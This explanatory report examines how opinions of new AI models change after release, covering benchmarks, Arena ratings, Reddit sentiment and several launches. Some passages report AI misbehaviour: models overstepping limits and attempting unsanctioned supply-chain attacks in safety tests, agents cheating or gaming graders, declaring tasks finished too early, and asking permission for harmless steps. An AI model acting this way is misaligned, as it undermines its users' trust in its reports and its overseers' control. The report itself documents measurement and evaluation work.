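# How quickly expert and public judgments of new AI models change

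## Who judges a new AI model and how a change of opinion is measured

A company releases an AI model by letting outsiders use it through an app or an API (an interface for other software), or by publishing its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) for anyone to download. After the release of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, reviewers, forum users, researchers, investors and the wider public form opinions of it, often within hours, and many revise them within weeks or months. Researchers track these changes through forum posts, blind votes, test scores, forecasts, share prices and opinion surveys.

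Online posts and investors' reactions can point to opposite judgments of the same model. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) compared Reddit posts from the 25 days before and after the release. The proportion of negative posts rose by 16.0 percentage points and the proportion of positive posts fell by 8.1 points. In the same weeks, investors treated R1 as a breakthrough, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell steeply on the idea that good models might need fewer chips. Many of the Reddit users were complaining about errors, downtime and failed logins, and those complaints don't show whether the investors were right.

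### Five groups of judges

Early testers and the press usually publish first. Early testers, such as reviewers, business customers and outside evaluators, get access from the maker before the public release. They may have had days or weeks to try the model on tasks of their own choosing, but they work under the maker's terms and sometimes on a version that differs from the public one. Reviewers lose credibility when a verdict is wrong, but they may also lose their invitation to test the next model if a verdict is harsh, whether or not it was right.

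Forum users experience the product as sold, including its price, usage limits and outages, and they use it in their own work. Rahimzadeh and colleagues caution that people on the Reddit forums they studied are probably more technically engaged than ordinary users and quicker to adopt new tools. Forum users also risk very little by posting a mistaken judgment.

AI experts and forecasters judge models by test results and technical reports as well as their own use. Some publish numerical forecasts, and a few are superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts. Their errors are public and dated. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, published an explanation of why experts had come to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work) later than before, just as opinion swung the other way. He said in *What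 the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the explanation might be the worst-timed thing he had ever put out.

Investors and traders can lose money the same day, so they have a reason to be careful. That doesn't make them experts on the model, but often they don't need to be. For example, someone who holds chip shares wants to know how many chips companies will buy and what other shareholders are about to conclude.

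The general public mostly learns about new models from headlines or from using whichever one a free app runs. Many people don't notice a particular release. A mistaken opinion has very little effect on the person who holds it, but such opinions add up when people vote or choose what to study. The five groups also overlap. For example, a programmer who posts on Reddit may own Nvidia shares.

### Benchmarks, Arena, time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

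A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so testers can give every model the same test. Once the best models all score near 100%, testers can no longer use the benchmark to tell them apart.

Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by people's preferences instead of an answer key. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site reveals the names only after the vote, and votes between named models do not count towards the ranking. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that gives each AI model a strength. Under this method, the chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Arena publishes the ratings on a scale like the one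 used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss.

Small gaps on that scale mean little. In the example ratings in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, OpenAI's o3 is rated 1079 (uncertainty range 1073 to 1086) and a later version of DeepSeek R1 is rated 1074 (1067 to 1082). The ranges overlap, and a five-point lead implies that voters prefer o3 only about 50.7% of the time. New models have wider ranges because they have fewer votes. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model can enter the ranking after 1,000 votes, though most collect more. A thousand votes against evenly matched rivals determine a rating only to within about 20 points either way. The rules also let a company test several unreleased versions under code names and see the results privately. If the company releases the version that scored highest, that version's initial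 score will tend to be too high, because part of its lead is luck. Arena marks such scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools that works through many steps, then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

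A two-hour horizon means that an agent has about even odds of success across tasks that take people two hours, though its odds on individual tasks vary. The agent itself usually takes less than two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are those of people new to the project.

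In a METR note (2026), one of the original work's main authors wrote that many readers overstate how precise the time horizon figures are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time, the period over which the horizon doubles, moved by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would move individual models' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the trend is safer to quote than any one model's figure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reworked the data for 228 tasks and 26 models and concluded that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

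By May 2026 METR was warning that time horizon estimates above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too easy for the best models. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on those that call for judgment (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR also had models design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

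The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. There were 41 in the version that Epoch AI's *Overview* describes. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out in full, borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is:

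expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. When a model's capability index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. The same improvement can therefore look modest or startling depending on which benchmark a company shows at launch.

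Only differences between index scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overstates a model's capability if developers have tuned the model to particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field.

Opinion moves faster than any of these measurements. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and skips some altogether; it added R1 to its chart on 6 March 2025, more than six weeks after the release. Leading models are also soon overtaken. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by o1, lasted only a little over three months. By the time people reach a considered verdict on a model, a better one may be available.

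### Four judgments that people confuse

Someone who calls a release disappointing may be judging the model's capability, the product's quality, the field's rate of progress, or how much the world will change. Different evidence is relevant to each.

The tests above try to measure capability, meaning which tasks the model can do and how reliably. The product also includes the model's price, limits, speed, manner and surrounding software, so a good model can be a bad product, as when R1's servers were overloaded. Judging the speed of the field requires comparing a series of models, and a single release adds only one data point. Predictions about the world also depend on what firms and governments do with the models and on how much of people's work resembles the tests.

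Wiblin places GPT-5's capability exactly on the existing trend but recalls that the public considered it a flop. Much of the anger on Reddit was about OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, an older model to which many users had become attached. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) noted that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, without the very large jumps he had thought possible. His conclusion and the users' complaints could both be correct, because he was judging the speed of the field and they were judging a product.

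The largest inferential step is from a model's capability to its effects in the world. METR says that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the people it is compared with are new to the task, the tasks cover few fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that a program cannot score. Wiblin makes a similar point about automating AI research, where writing code is only one part of the work and takes up a shrinking share of staff time.

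### What counts as a swing

A swing is a measured change in a group's judgment over a stated period. It has a size, a speed and a persistence. For example, if 30% of posts about a model are negative before its release, 46% two weeks later and 34% after three months, the first swing has a size of 16 points and a speed of 8 points a week. Its persistence at three months is a quarter, because 4 of the 16 points remain. The fall from 46% to 34% is a second swing, and it is a reversal because it undoes most of the first swing in the same group.

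People who describe a change of opinion in words seldom give all these numbers. The Reddit data come closer. Rahimzadeh and colleagues had a language model classify each post as positive, neutral or negative, then calculated the sentiment share, the percentage of posts in each class. They subtracted the share before a release from the share after it, using windows of equal length on each side. To limit the overlap between releases, they set the window at 25 days for DeepSeek, 46 for OpenAI, 104 for Google and 131 for Elon Musk's xAI. A figure for Google is thus an average over more than three months. They concede that the method may smooth out brief reactions, and they suspect that some of the shift after Google's Gemini 2.5 lasted only several weeks.

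The classifier also adds error, because it labels more posts as positive or negative than human readers do. On 150 posts labelled by three people, it marked 51 as negative and 34 as positive, while the human majority marked 42 and 26. If this bias is the same before and after a release, much of it cancels when one share is subtracted from the other, so the change in a sentiment share is more reliable than the share itself.

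### Conversion and composition

A group's average opinion can move because people change their minds or because different people turn up. To separate the two, divide the posts into groups. Let w be a group's weight, meaning its share of all posts, and s the share of that group's posts that are negative. Then, summing over the groups:

total change = Σ w_before × (s_after − s_before) + Σ (w_after − w_before) × s_after

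The first sum is the conversion effect, the part of the swing that comes from the same people changing their minds. The second is the composition effect, the part that comes from people joining or leaving the discussion. Here is an invented forum on which nobody changes their mind:

| Group | Share of posts before | Share of posts after | Negative before | Negative after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars | 80% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
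| Newcomers | 20% | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Whole forum | 100% | 100% | 28% | 48% |

The negative share rises by 20 points. The conversion effect is zero because s is unchanged in both groups. The composition effect is (0.3 − 0.8) × 20 + (0.7 − 0.2) × 60 = −10 + 30 = 20 points, which accounts for the entire rise.

If the regulars instead grew fonder of the model, and only 10% of their posts were negative after the release, the forum's negative share would still rise from 28% to 45%. The conversion effect would be −8 points and the composition effect +25 points. A chart of the average would show a backlash even though everybody who changed their mind became more favourable.

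The split depends partly on the choice of weights. For the same forum, weighting the changes of mind by the later group sizes and the changes in size by the earlier opinions would give −3 and +20. The split also depends on how the groups are defined, because the formula does not capture turnover within a group. Only data that follow the same individuals can isolate conversion cleanly.

Opinion of R1 seems to have turned negative mostly because new people started posting. Rahimzadeh and colleagues counted 119 posts that mentioned only R1's maker or its models in the window before the release and 2,253 in the window after it. If the earlier posters had kept posting at their old rate, they would have written about 5% of the later posts, so the later average would almost entirely reflect the newcomers' opinion. Rahimzadeh and colleagues also attribute the negative turn to a larger audience that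 could not get access. The average also depends on the forum. Over the whole study period, 36.7% of posts about Anthropic's models were negative on forums devoted to its Claude models, against 28.7% elsewhere, so the average could move by several points if posts shifted between the two, even if nobody changed their mind.

### The sampling error of a share

Even with a constant mix of people, a share that comes from few posts jumps about. If the posts were independent random draws, the standard error of a share s among n posts would be:

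standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

If 40% of 100 posts are negative, the standard error of that share is 4.9 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice the standard error, so the underlying share could plausibly be between 30% and 50%. The margin for the difference between two windows of 100 posts each is nearly 14 points, so a 10-point swing between them could easily be chance. Reducing the margin on a single share to 3 points takes about 1,000 posts.

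DeepSeek's earlier model V2 is the extreme case in the Reddit data. Its negative share rose by 33 points after release, but with only six posts in each window, that was a difference of two posts. R1's swing is more reliable. With 119 posts before release, 2,253 after, and a negative share of around 38% (the average for the whole dataset), the measured rise of 16 points has a margin of about 9 points, giving a range of 7 to 25. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the small number of posts before release, so collecting more posts afterwards would hardly reduce it.

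The real margins of error are wider still, because posts are not independent. Rahimzadeh and colleagues note that the same users post repeatedly and that discussion comes in bursts. If 100 posts came from 50 people who each posted the same opinion twice, they would provide only as much information as 50 independent posts, and the margin on a 40% share would grow from just under 10 percentage points to almost 14.

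## How first impressions form in the days around a launch

People start to form opinions of a new model before most of them can use it. Nearly all the information then comes from the maker, which decides who may test the model, which scores to publish and when everyone may talk about it. Next, users try the model themselves, and then the maker fixes problems. Tests by outsiders usually come last.

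### From early access to outside tests

A model's maker picks its early testers, often weeks before release. Some are evaluators who run set tests, such as SecureBio, which checks whether models could help someone misuse biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave it access on 26 October 2026, 22 days before the release, and it delivered its final report on 13 November. Other early testers are commentators with large followings, who try the model on their own work and judge how good it is to work with. These commentators can mislead readers because the maker chose them and the version they try may be unfinished.

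Commentators and reporters usually accept an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set hour. It gives them time to test, since nobody gains by rushing. It also makes many reviews appear at once, and readers may take them for independent verdicts even if all the reviewers tried the same version. If the errors of n reviewers have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), their average is only as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent reviewers:

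equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, five reviewers are worth 5/3, or about 1.7 independent ones. Even a thousand would be worth just under 2.

On launch day the maker publishes a table of benchmark scores and a demonstration, and often briefs reporters. Readers conclude that the model leads its rivals by some margin, but part of that margin can come from the choice of benchmarks. Suppose a new model and a rival are equally good, and their scores on 20 benchmarks differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the maker shows only the five benchmarks on which its model did best against the rival, its average lead on those five will be about 3.6 points.

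Test conditions can greatly affect a model's score. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well models handle unfamiliar problems. Ordinary runs of other leading models had scored far lower. But Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, pointed out that OpenAI had used its own harness, the software that gives a model its task and carries out its actions, and that the other models may have run under different conditions. In August, Nvidia had reached 100% on the public part of the same test with its own harness. The scores therefore reflect both the model and the harness.

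Reporters and forum users repeat or dispute the maker's claims within minutes. They mostly add single examples, and the striking ones spread. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. If one user in a thousand got a ridiculous answer, 700,000 people would have something to post. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a collection of reactions to that model, Mowshowitz mentions a critic who looks for questions that models answer especially badly. The critic's post about GPT-5 had 26.8 million views.

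A quick test can still be useful if the tester repeats it on every model. The developer Simon Willison asks each new one to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. On the day GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that its price per token (a short piece of text) was 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. His drawing cost 37% less than before at the "high" effort setting, 48% less at the next setting up and 40% more at the maximum. One drawing per setting is too few to generalize about costs, but the results show that a customer couldn't work out the bill from the price list alone.

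The public often gets something different from what early testers had. A company may give paying customers a stronger model than free users, or run one version in its app and another in its API. Ben Hylak, whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that software companies had adopted GPT-5 by simply replacing the name of an Anthropic model in their code. Their customers were judging GPT-5 in software designed for an Anthropic model.

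Developers change their products in response to complaints, sometimes within a day. Judgments from the first and fifth days after a launch may therefore be about different versions of the product, and a reader who compares them will think that opinion of the same model has changed.

Independent measurements come last, partly because thorough tests take time. Some evaluators test a model before its release but publish afterwards. They usually describe their methods well, but they measure only a few abilities, and readers tend to judge the whole model by its result on one of them.

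### Llama 4 on Arena, April 2025

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday 5 April 2025, and let anyone download their weights. In its announcement, Meta gave Maverick's rating on Arena, then called LMArena, as 1417, which put it second on the site. Meta also said, less prominently, that the rating belonged to an experimental version optimised for conversation.

Over the next two days, people who compared the two versions noticed that the experimental one gave longer, chattier answers with many emojis. LMArena then released more than 2,000 of the contests so people could read what voters had preferred. It said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters, and it changed its rules. About a week after the launch, LMArena had enough votes to rank the downloadable version, which came 32nd.

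Voters did prefer the experimental version's answers, but readers of the announcement could easily mistake this for a judgment of a different model, because both were named Maverick.

Opinion of Llama 4 fell quickly, and not only because of the ranking. Some users accused Meta of training the models on benchmark questions, which Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied. He blamed uneven quality on the companies hosting the models, which he said needed several days to set them up properly. The fall in opinion alone doesn't show how much each cause contributed. The episode did lasting damage to the Llama 4 name. Four months later the AI researcher Jeremy Howard wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that every lab would have its "Llama 4 moment" and that OpenAI had just had one with GPT-5.

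### GPT-5's launch week, August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 after months of publicity. Until then ChatGPT users had picked from a menu of models, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a "very confusing mess" in a press briefing. OpenAI replaced the menu with a group of models under one name (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*). Some were fast and cheap, and others reasoned at length before answering. A program called a router chose one for each request. GPT-4o and the other older models disappeared from the menu.

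Reviews in the first 24 hours were mixed. Willison, who had early access, called GPT-5 his new favourite model but not a dramatic departure, according to The Star's *OpenAI's GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day*. The economist Tyler Cowen, another early tester, found it much better than OpenAI's o3 on the topics that interest him. ChatGPT users posted examples of the model's simple mistakes in arithmetic and spelling, and Reddit's ChatGPT forum was filling with complaints about the missing models.

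On Friday 8 August Altman attributed part of the trouble to the router, which he said had been broken for a good part of the day and made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy*. He also promised more access to the reasoning mode and a way to return to the older models. On Saturday OpenAI put the reasoning versions in the main menu and let users see which model had answered them. On Sunday Altman confirmed that GPT-4o would return and said paying users could expect 3,000 reasoning requests a week. GPT-4o came back only for subscribers paying at least $20 a month.

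A broken router can make a good model look bad even though the model itself hasn't changed. Suppose GPT-5's reasoning model answers 80% of hard questions correctly, its fast model answers 40%, and the router sends one in three hard questions to the reasoning model. Users will then get correct answers to about 53% of their hard questions (⅓ × 80 + ⅔ × 40). If the router fails and sends everything to the fast model, they will get 40%. Experienced users who always pick the reasoning model by hand will get 80%. Users in all three situations will say they are judging GPT-5.

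The figure of one in three is plausible. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access and called GPT-5 "a very big deal", found that it treated one of his requests as easy about two-thirds of the time. He warned that people who didn't choose a version themselves sometimes got one of the best models available and sometimes one of the worst, possibly within the same conversation. Early testers knew which version to choose, which probably explains some of the gap between their opinions and the public's.

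Most of the complaints that Mowshowitz and the press collected were about the product:

| Complaint | What it concerned | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Older models had vanished without warning | Product | Brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers |
| The router sent hard questions to weak models | Product | Repaired the router and showed users which model had answered |
| Low limits on reasoning | Product | Raised the limits |
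| Short, curt answers | Product (the model's manner) | Promised a warmer manner |
| Little improvement on o3 in hard mathematics | Model | Promised continual updates |
| Invented references and wrong facts | Model, if users knew which one had answered | Promised continual updates |

OpenAI could fix the router and the limits in days because neither required training a new model. The complaints about the model itself were milder but lasted longer. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for instance, saw at most a slight improvement over o3 in his field, and GPT-5's most expensive version gave him a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. He first thought web search was a bit better, but within hours he called it "MUCH improved" after GPT-5 found a reference he had been seeking for days.

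People also compared GPT-5 with different models. Commentators who already used o3 saw a small improvement, while most people used the free version of ChatGPT and many had never tried a reasoning model. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster, called GPT-5 a small step for intelligence and a giant leap for normal people. After using it for most of a week, Mowshowitz thought the model was good but not great and the launch was botched, but he expected users to be happy once things settled. He found that his Twitter followers, a fairly expert group, were about evenly split. Platformer's advice that launch day is the worst day to review a model seems sound, given how much OpenAI changed in the first four days.

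### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

The public had to wait for access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI held a closed briefing for reporters on 3 September 2026, and had sent its launch materials in advance to VentureBeat, Franzen's outlet. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Franzen quoted this in his headline, as did Axios in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

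Most users couldn't judge GPT-6 Astra at launch because they didn't have access to it. The first customers to get it were businesses in Daybreak, an OpenAI programme restricted to approved organisations. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that OpenAI had classed the model as its first to reach the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. The headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Schoon, 2026) described it as a model "that you can't use just yet". A day later, it began to reach Business customers and individuals on plans costing $100 or $200 a month, according to *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026). Programmers paid $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

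The expectation gap is the difference between what a launch shows or promises and what users can use. On 3 September it was very wide, and early coverage had to rely on OpenAI's figures and on people OpenAI had selected. Phased access also creates a composition effect, because the first users are organisations with the money and staff to set the model up well, and later users are individuals who compare it with something cheaper. Average opinion could therefore fall as access widens.

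Outside tests supported some of the launch claims and undermined others. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty class. These are large gains in one field, but the tests did not measure Astra's skill with spreadsheets or websites, the focus of OpenAI's demonstration.

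OpenAI also called Astra its best-aligned model, meaning the one most likely to act as its users intend. In OpenAI's own test of whether models overstep their limits when a task is hard or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the institute's simulations. The institute had tested Astra before its release, but readers did not see the results until 25 days after launch.

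### GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, and this time paying subscribers got it the same day. OpenAI presented it in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* as a model for the hardest professional projects. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that the model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

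Many of the early testers published harsh reviews that day, which Wright (2026) collected in *Anthropic Could Be the Real Winner in OpenAI's Latest Model Release*. The investor Matt Shumer called GPT-6.2 Astra and its cheaper sibling Sol "essentially unusable", mainly because they kept asking permission for harmless steps such as downloading a file. He thought they were dramatically worse than OpenAI's previous models. Dan Shipper, an entrepreneur who writes about AI, was disappointed by the writing, coding and design compared with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick found Astra hard to steer and often frustrating, but it did well when he gave it an ambitious project, a simulated ride in a space elevator. Others complained that the model got into unproductive loops and declared tasks finished too early, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

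The next day Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product work at OpenAI, offered an explanation. He wrote that OpenAI had given the commentators access "a while ago" and had made many changes in the last three or four days, and that he was fairly sure nobody had tested again since. He contrasted their verdicts with the better mood among ordinary users. Shipper replied that his company had kept testing during those days, that OpenAI hadn't told it about any changes, and that it would have restarted its tests from scratch if it had known.

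OpenAI was still adjusting the model late in development. SecureBio found that an early variant, with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop dangerous orders of biological material. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request. A model's behaviour can therefore change a lot before launch, but this example concerns only refusals, so we can't tell from it whether the final changes fixed the faults that Shumer and Shipper described.

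The complaints mostly continued after everyone had the new version, so the old version was probably not their only cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported ten days after the release that most of the feedback was negative. Some of that feedback may have come from the early testers, or from people who had read their reviews, so his report isn't an independent check. But Altman had conceded at launch that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with", which suggests that the company knew of a real fault.

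Some people may also have judged the new model without knowing it. On 2 November, 凤凰网's *GPT-6.2 Astra疑已灰度内测* (2026) reported claims by users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that GPT-6.2 Astra was already handling about a fifth of some accounts' requests while the menu still showed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. If they were right, a comparison of opinion before and after 17 November would understate the change, because some of the "before" posts would describe the new model.

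Within three weeks of the release, outside organisations had published several measurements. The one that attracted most attention was the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. Zero Energy is a simulated company network on which an AI agent has to find and carry out an attack without human help. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network had been through a security design review, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

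The model succeeded in all twelve runs, so its true success rate on this network is very probably above 78%. At that rate, twelve successes in a row would happen only about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). However, the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A member of the public attacking a real company with the released version would face a much harder task.

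The result also doesn't show whether the new model was worse than its predecessor, as Shumer claimed. GPT-6 Astra solved the network in every completed run too, so the test was too easy to separate the two. The result does rule out a collapse in this ability, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the network.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Averaged over 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Mowshowitz, by contrast, warned users about cheating and thought Astra was good at producing whatever an automatic grader would score highly. The test results and Mowshowitz's view may both be right, since an agent can obey the rules of a task and still deliver something its user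 didn't want.

The model ranked at or near the top on general capability tests, and it matched Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But SecureBio found mixed changes in biology and no distinct jump.

### Whether early testers see what benchmarks miss

There are good reasons to think the early testers found real faults that the benchmarks did not detect. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions, but much of the difficulty in ordinary work is finding out what someone wants. Several testers with different jobs independently made similar complaints, and Altman partly agreed with them. Neither the institute nor Gray Swan had tried to measure whether the model was pleasant or efficient to work with.

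A benchmark can reward behaviour that testers dislike. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, four times the previous best of 9.3%, set by Fable 5.2. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose post Mowshowitz quotes, attributed much of the gain to healthcare and insurance tasks, where the model asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. Shumer had objected to the model's requests for permission. The score and the review can both be accurate, because asking first is sensible when an agent is handling medical records but tiresome when it is downloading a file.

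The testers found the model frustrating to use and wrongly concluded that it was less capable. Shumer judged it a major step back in both capability and user experience. Mollick, who used the same model before launch, also had to push it harder than its rivals, but he got a good result on a difficult project. When a model needs more guidance, a few hours of ordinary use will understate what it can do with that guidance or a good harness.

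Early testers are not consistently harsher or kinder than the public, so readers cannot correct for the difference by assuming either. Early testers of GPT-5 were more favourable than the public, probably because they knew how to avoid the router. Early testers of GPT-6.2 Astra were harsher, at least according to Sottiaux. Mollick had early access to both models and described his own experience accurately each time, praising GPT-5 and expressing serious reservations about GPT-6.2 Astra.

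How much weight the reviews deserve therefore depends on the decision. An office manager choosing an assistant should give considerable weight to Shipper and Mollick, because their experience resembles what the staff will go through. Someone defending a company's network should give them almost none, because an attacker will put up with an irritating model if it can break in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre took the defender's view. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 2 December that the centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience now, fifteen days after Shumer called the model unusable.

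## How forum users' opinions changed after releases

Launch-week reviews come from a small number of people. Measuring whether and how much a larger group changed its opinion requires thousands of posts about many releases, all sorted the same way. Rahimzadeh and colleagues assembled such a collection from Reddit, covering October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, to December 2025. They used it to measure the reaction to 35 releases by six companies.

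### How the Reddit study worked

The researchers collected nearly 850,000 posts from 20 forums about AI models or their makers and left out about 181,000 that users or moderators had deleted. That left 668,063 posts, 68% of them from two forums about ChatGPT and OpenAI. If moderators deleted repetitive complaints on the busiest days, the collection understates the backlash then. It may also include posts written by AI, which the researchers had no reliable way to identify.

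A language model listed the AI models named in each post. People write these names in many ways, so the researchers gave it a list of 189 known versions and told it not to guess. It found mentions in about 363,000 posts. One researcher then read 397 posts and found 601 mentions, 83% of which the language model had identified exactly. It got the company right every time, but about 70% of all the mentions it extracted gave only a company or a product family, such as Claude, without a version.

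The same language model classified the sentiment of each post. In the check against three human readers, it identified 40 of the 42 posts that most of them considered negative. It was worse at recognising praise, as most of them agreed with only 22 of its 34 positive labels. The readers' agreement with one another was 0.71, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because of the model's weaker results on praise, changes in the negative share are more trustworthy than changes in the positive share.

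For the comparisons around releases, the researchers kept only posts that had text and named a single AI model. This excluded posts about switching from ChatGPT to Claude, for example. The posts did not have to be about the new model. The figures for GPT-5 cover posts about any OpenAI model, so a post that praised the retired GPT-4o and named no other model could count as positive.

The researchers set the length of each release window to the shortest gap between two of the company's releases, which was 55 days for Anthropic and 64 for Meta. For OpenAI they used the second-shortest gap, because GPT-4.1 and o3 came out within days of each other. The windows for Google and xAI are much longer, so a brief reaction can have little effect on the average. For example, if Google's negative share rose by 15 points for three weeks and then returned to normal, the average over its 104-day window would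 rise by only about 3 points (15 × 21/104), assuming people posted at a steady rate.

Long windows also include other events. In the 104 days after Gemini 2.5 came out, Google replaced the model with a newer version, held its annual developer conference and changed the limits on free use. Windows for successive releases can also share posts. Claude 4.5 came out 55 days after Claude 4.1, so the same 2,695 posts were used to measure opinion after Claude 4.1 and before Claude 4.5.

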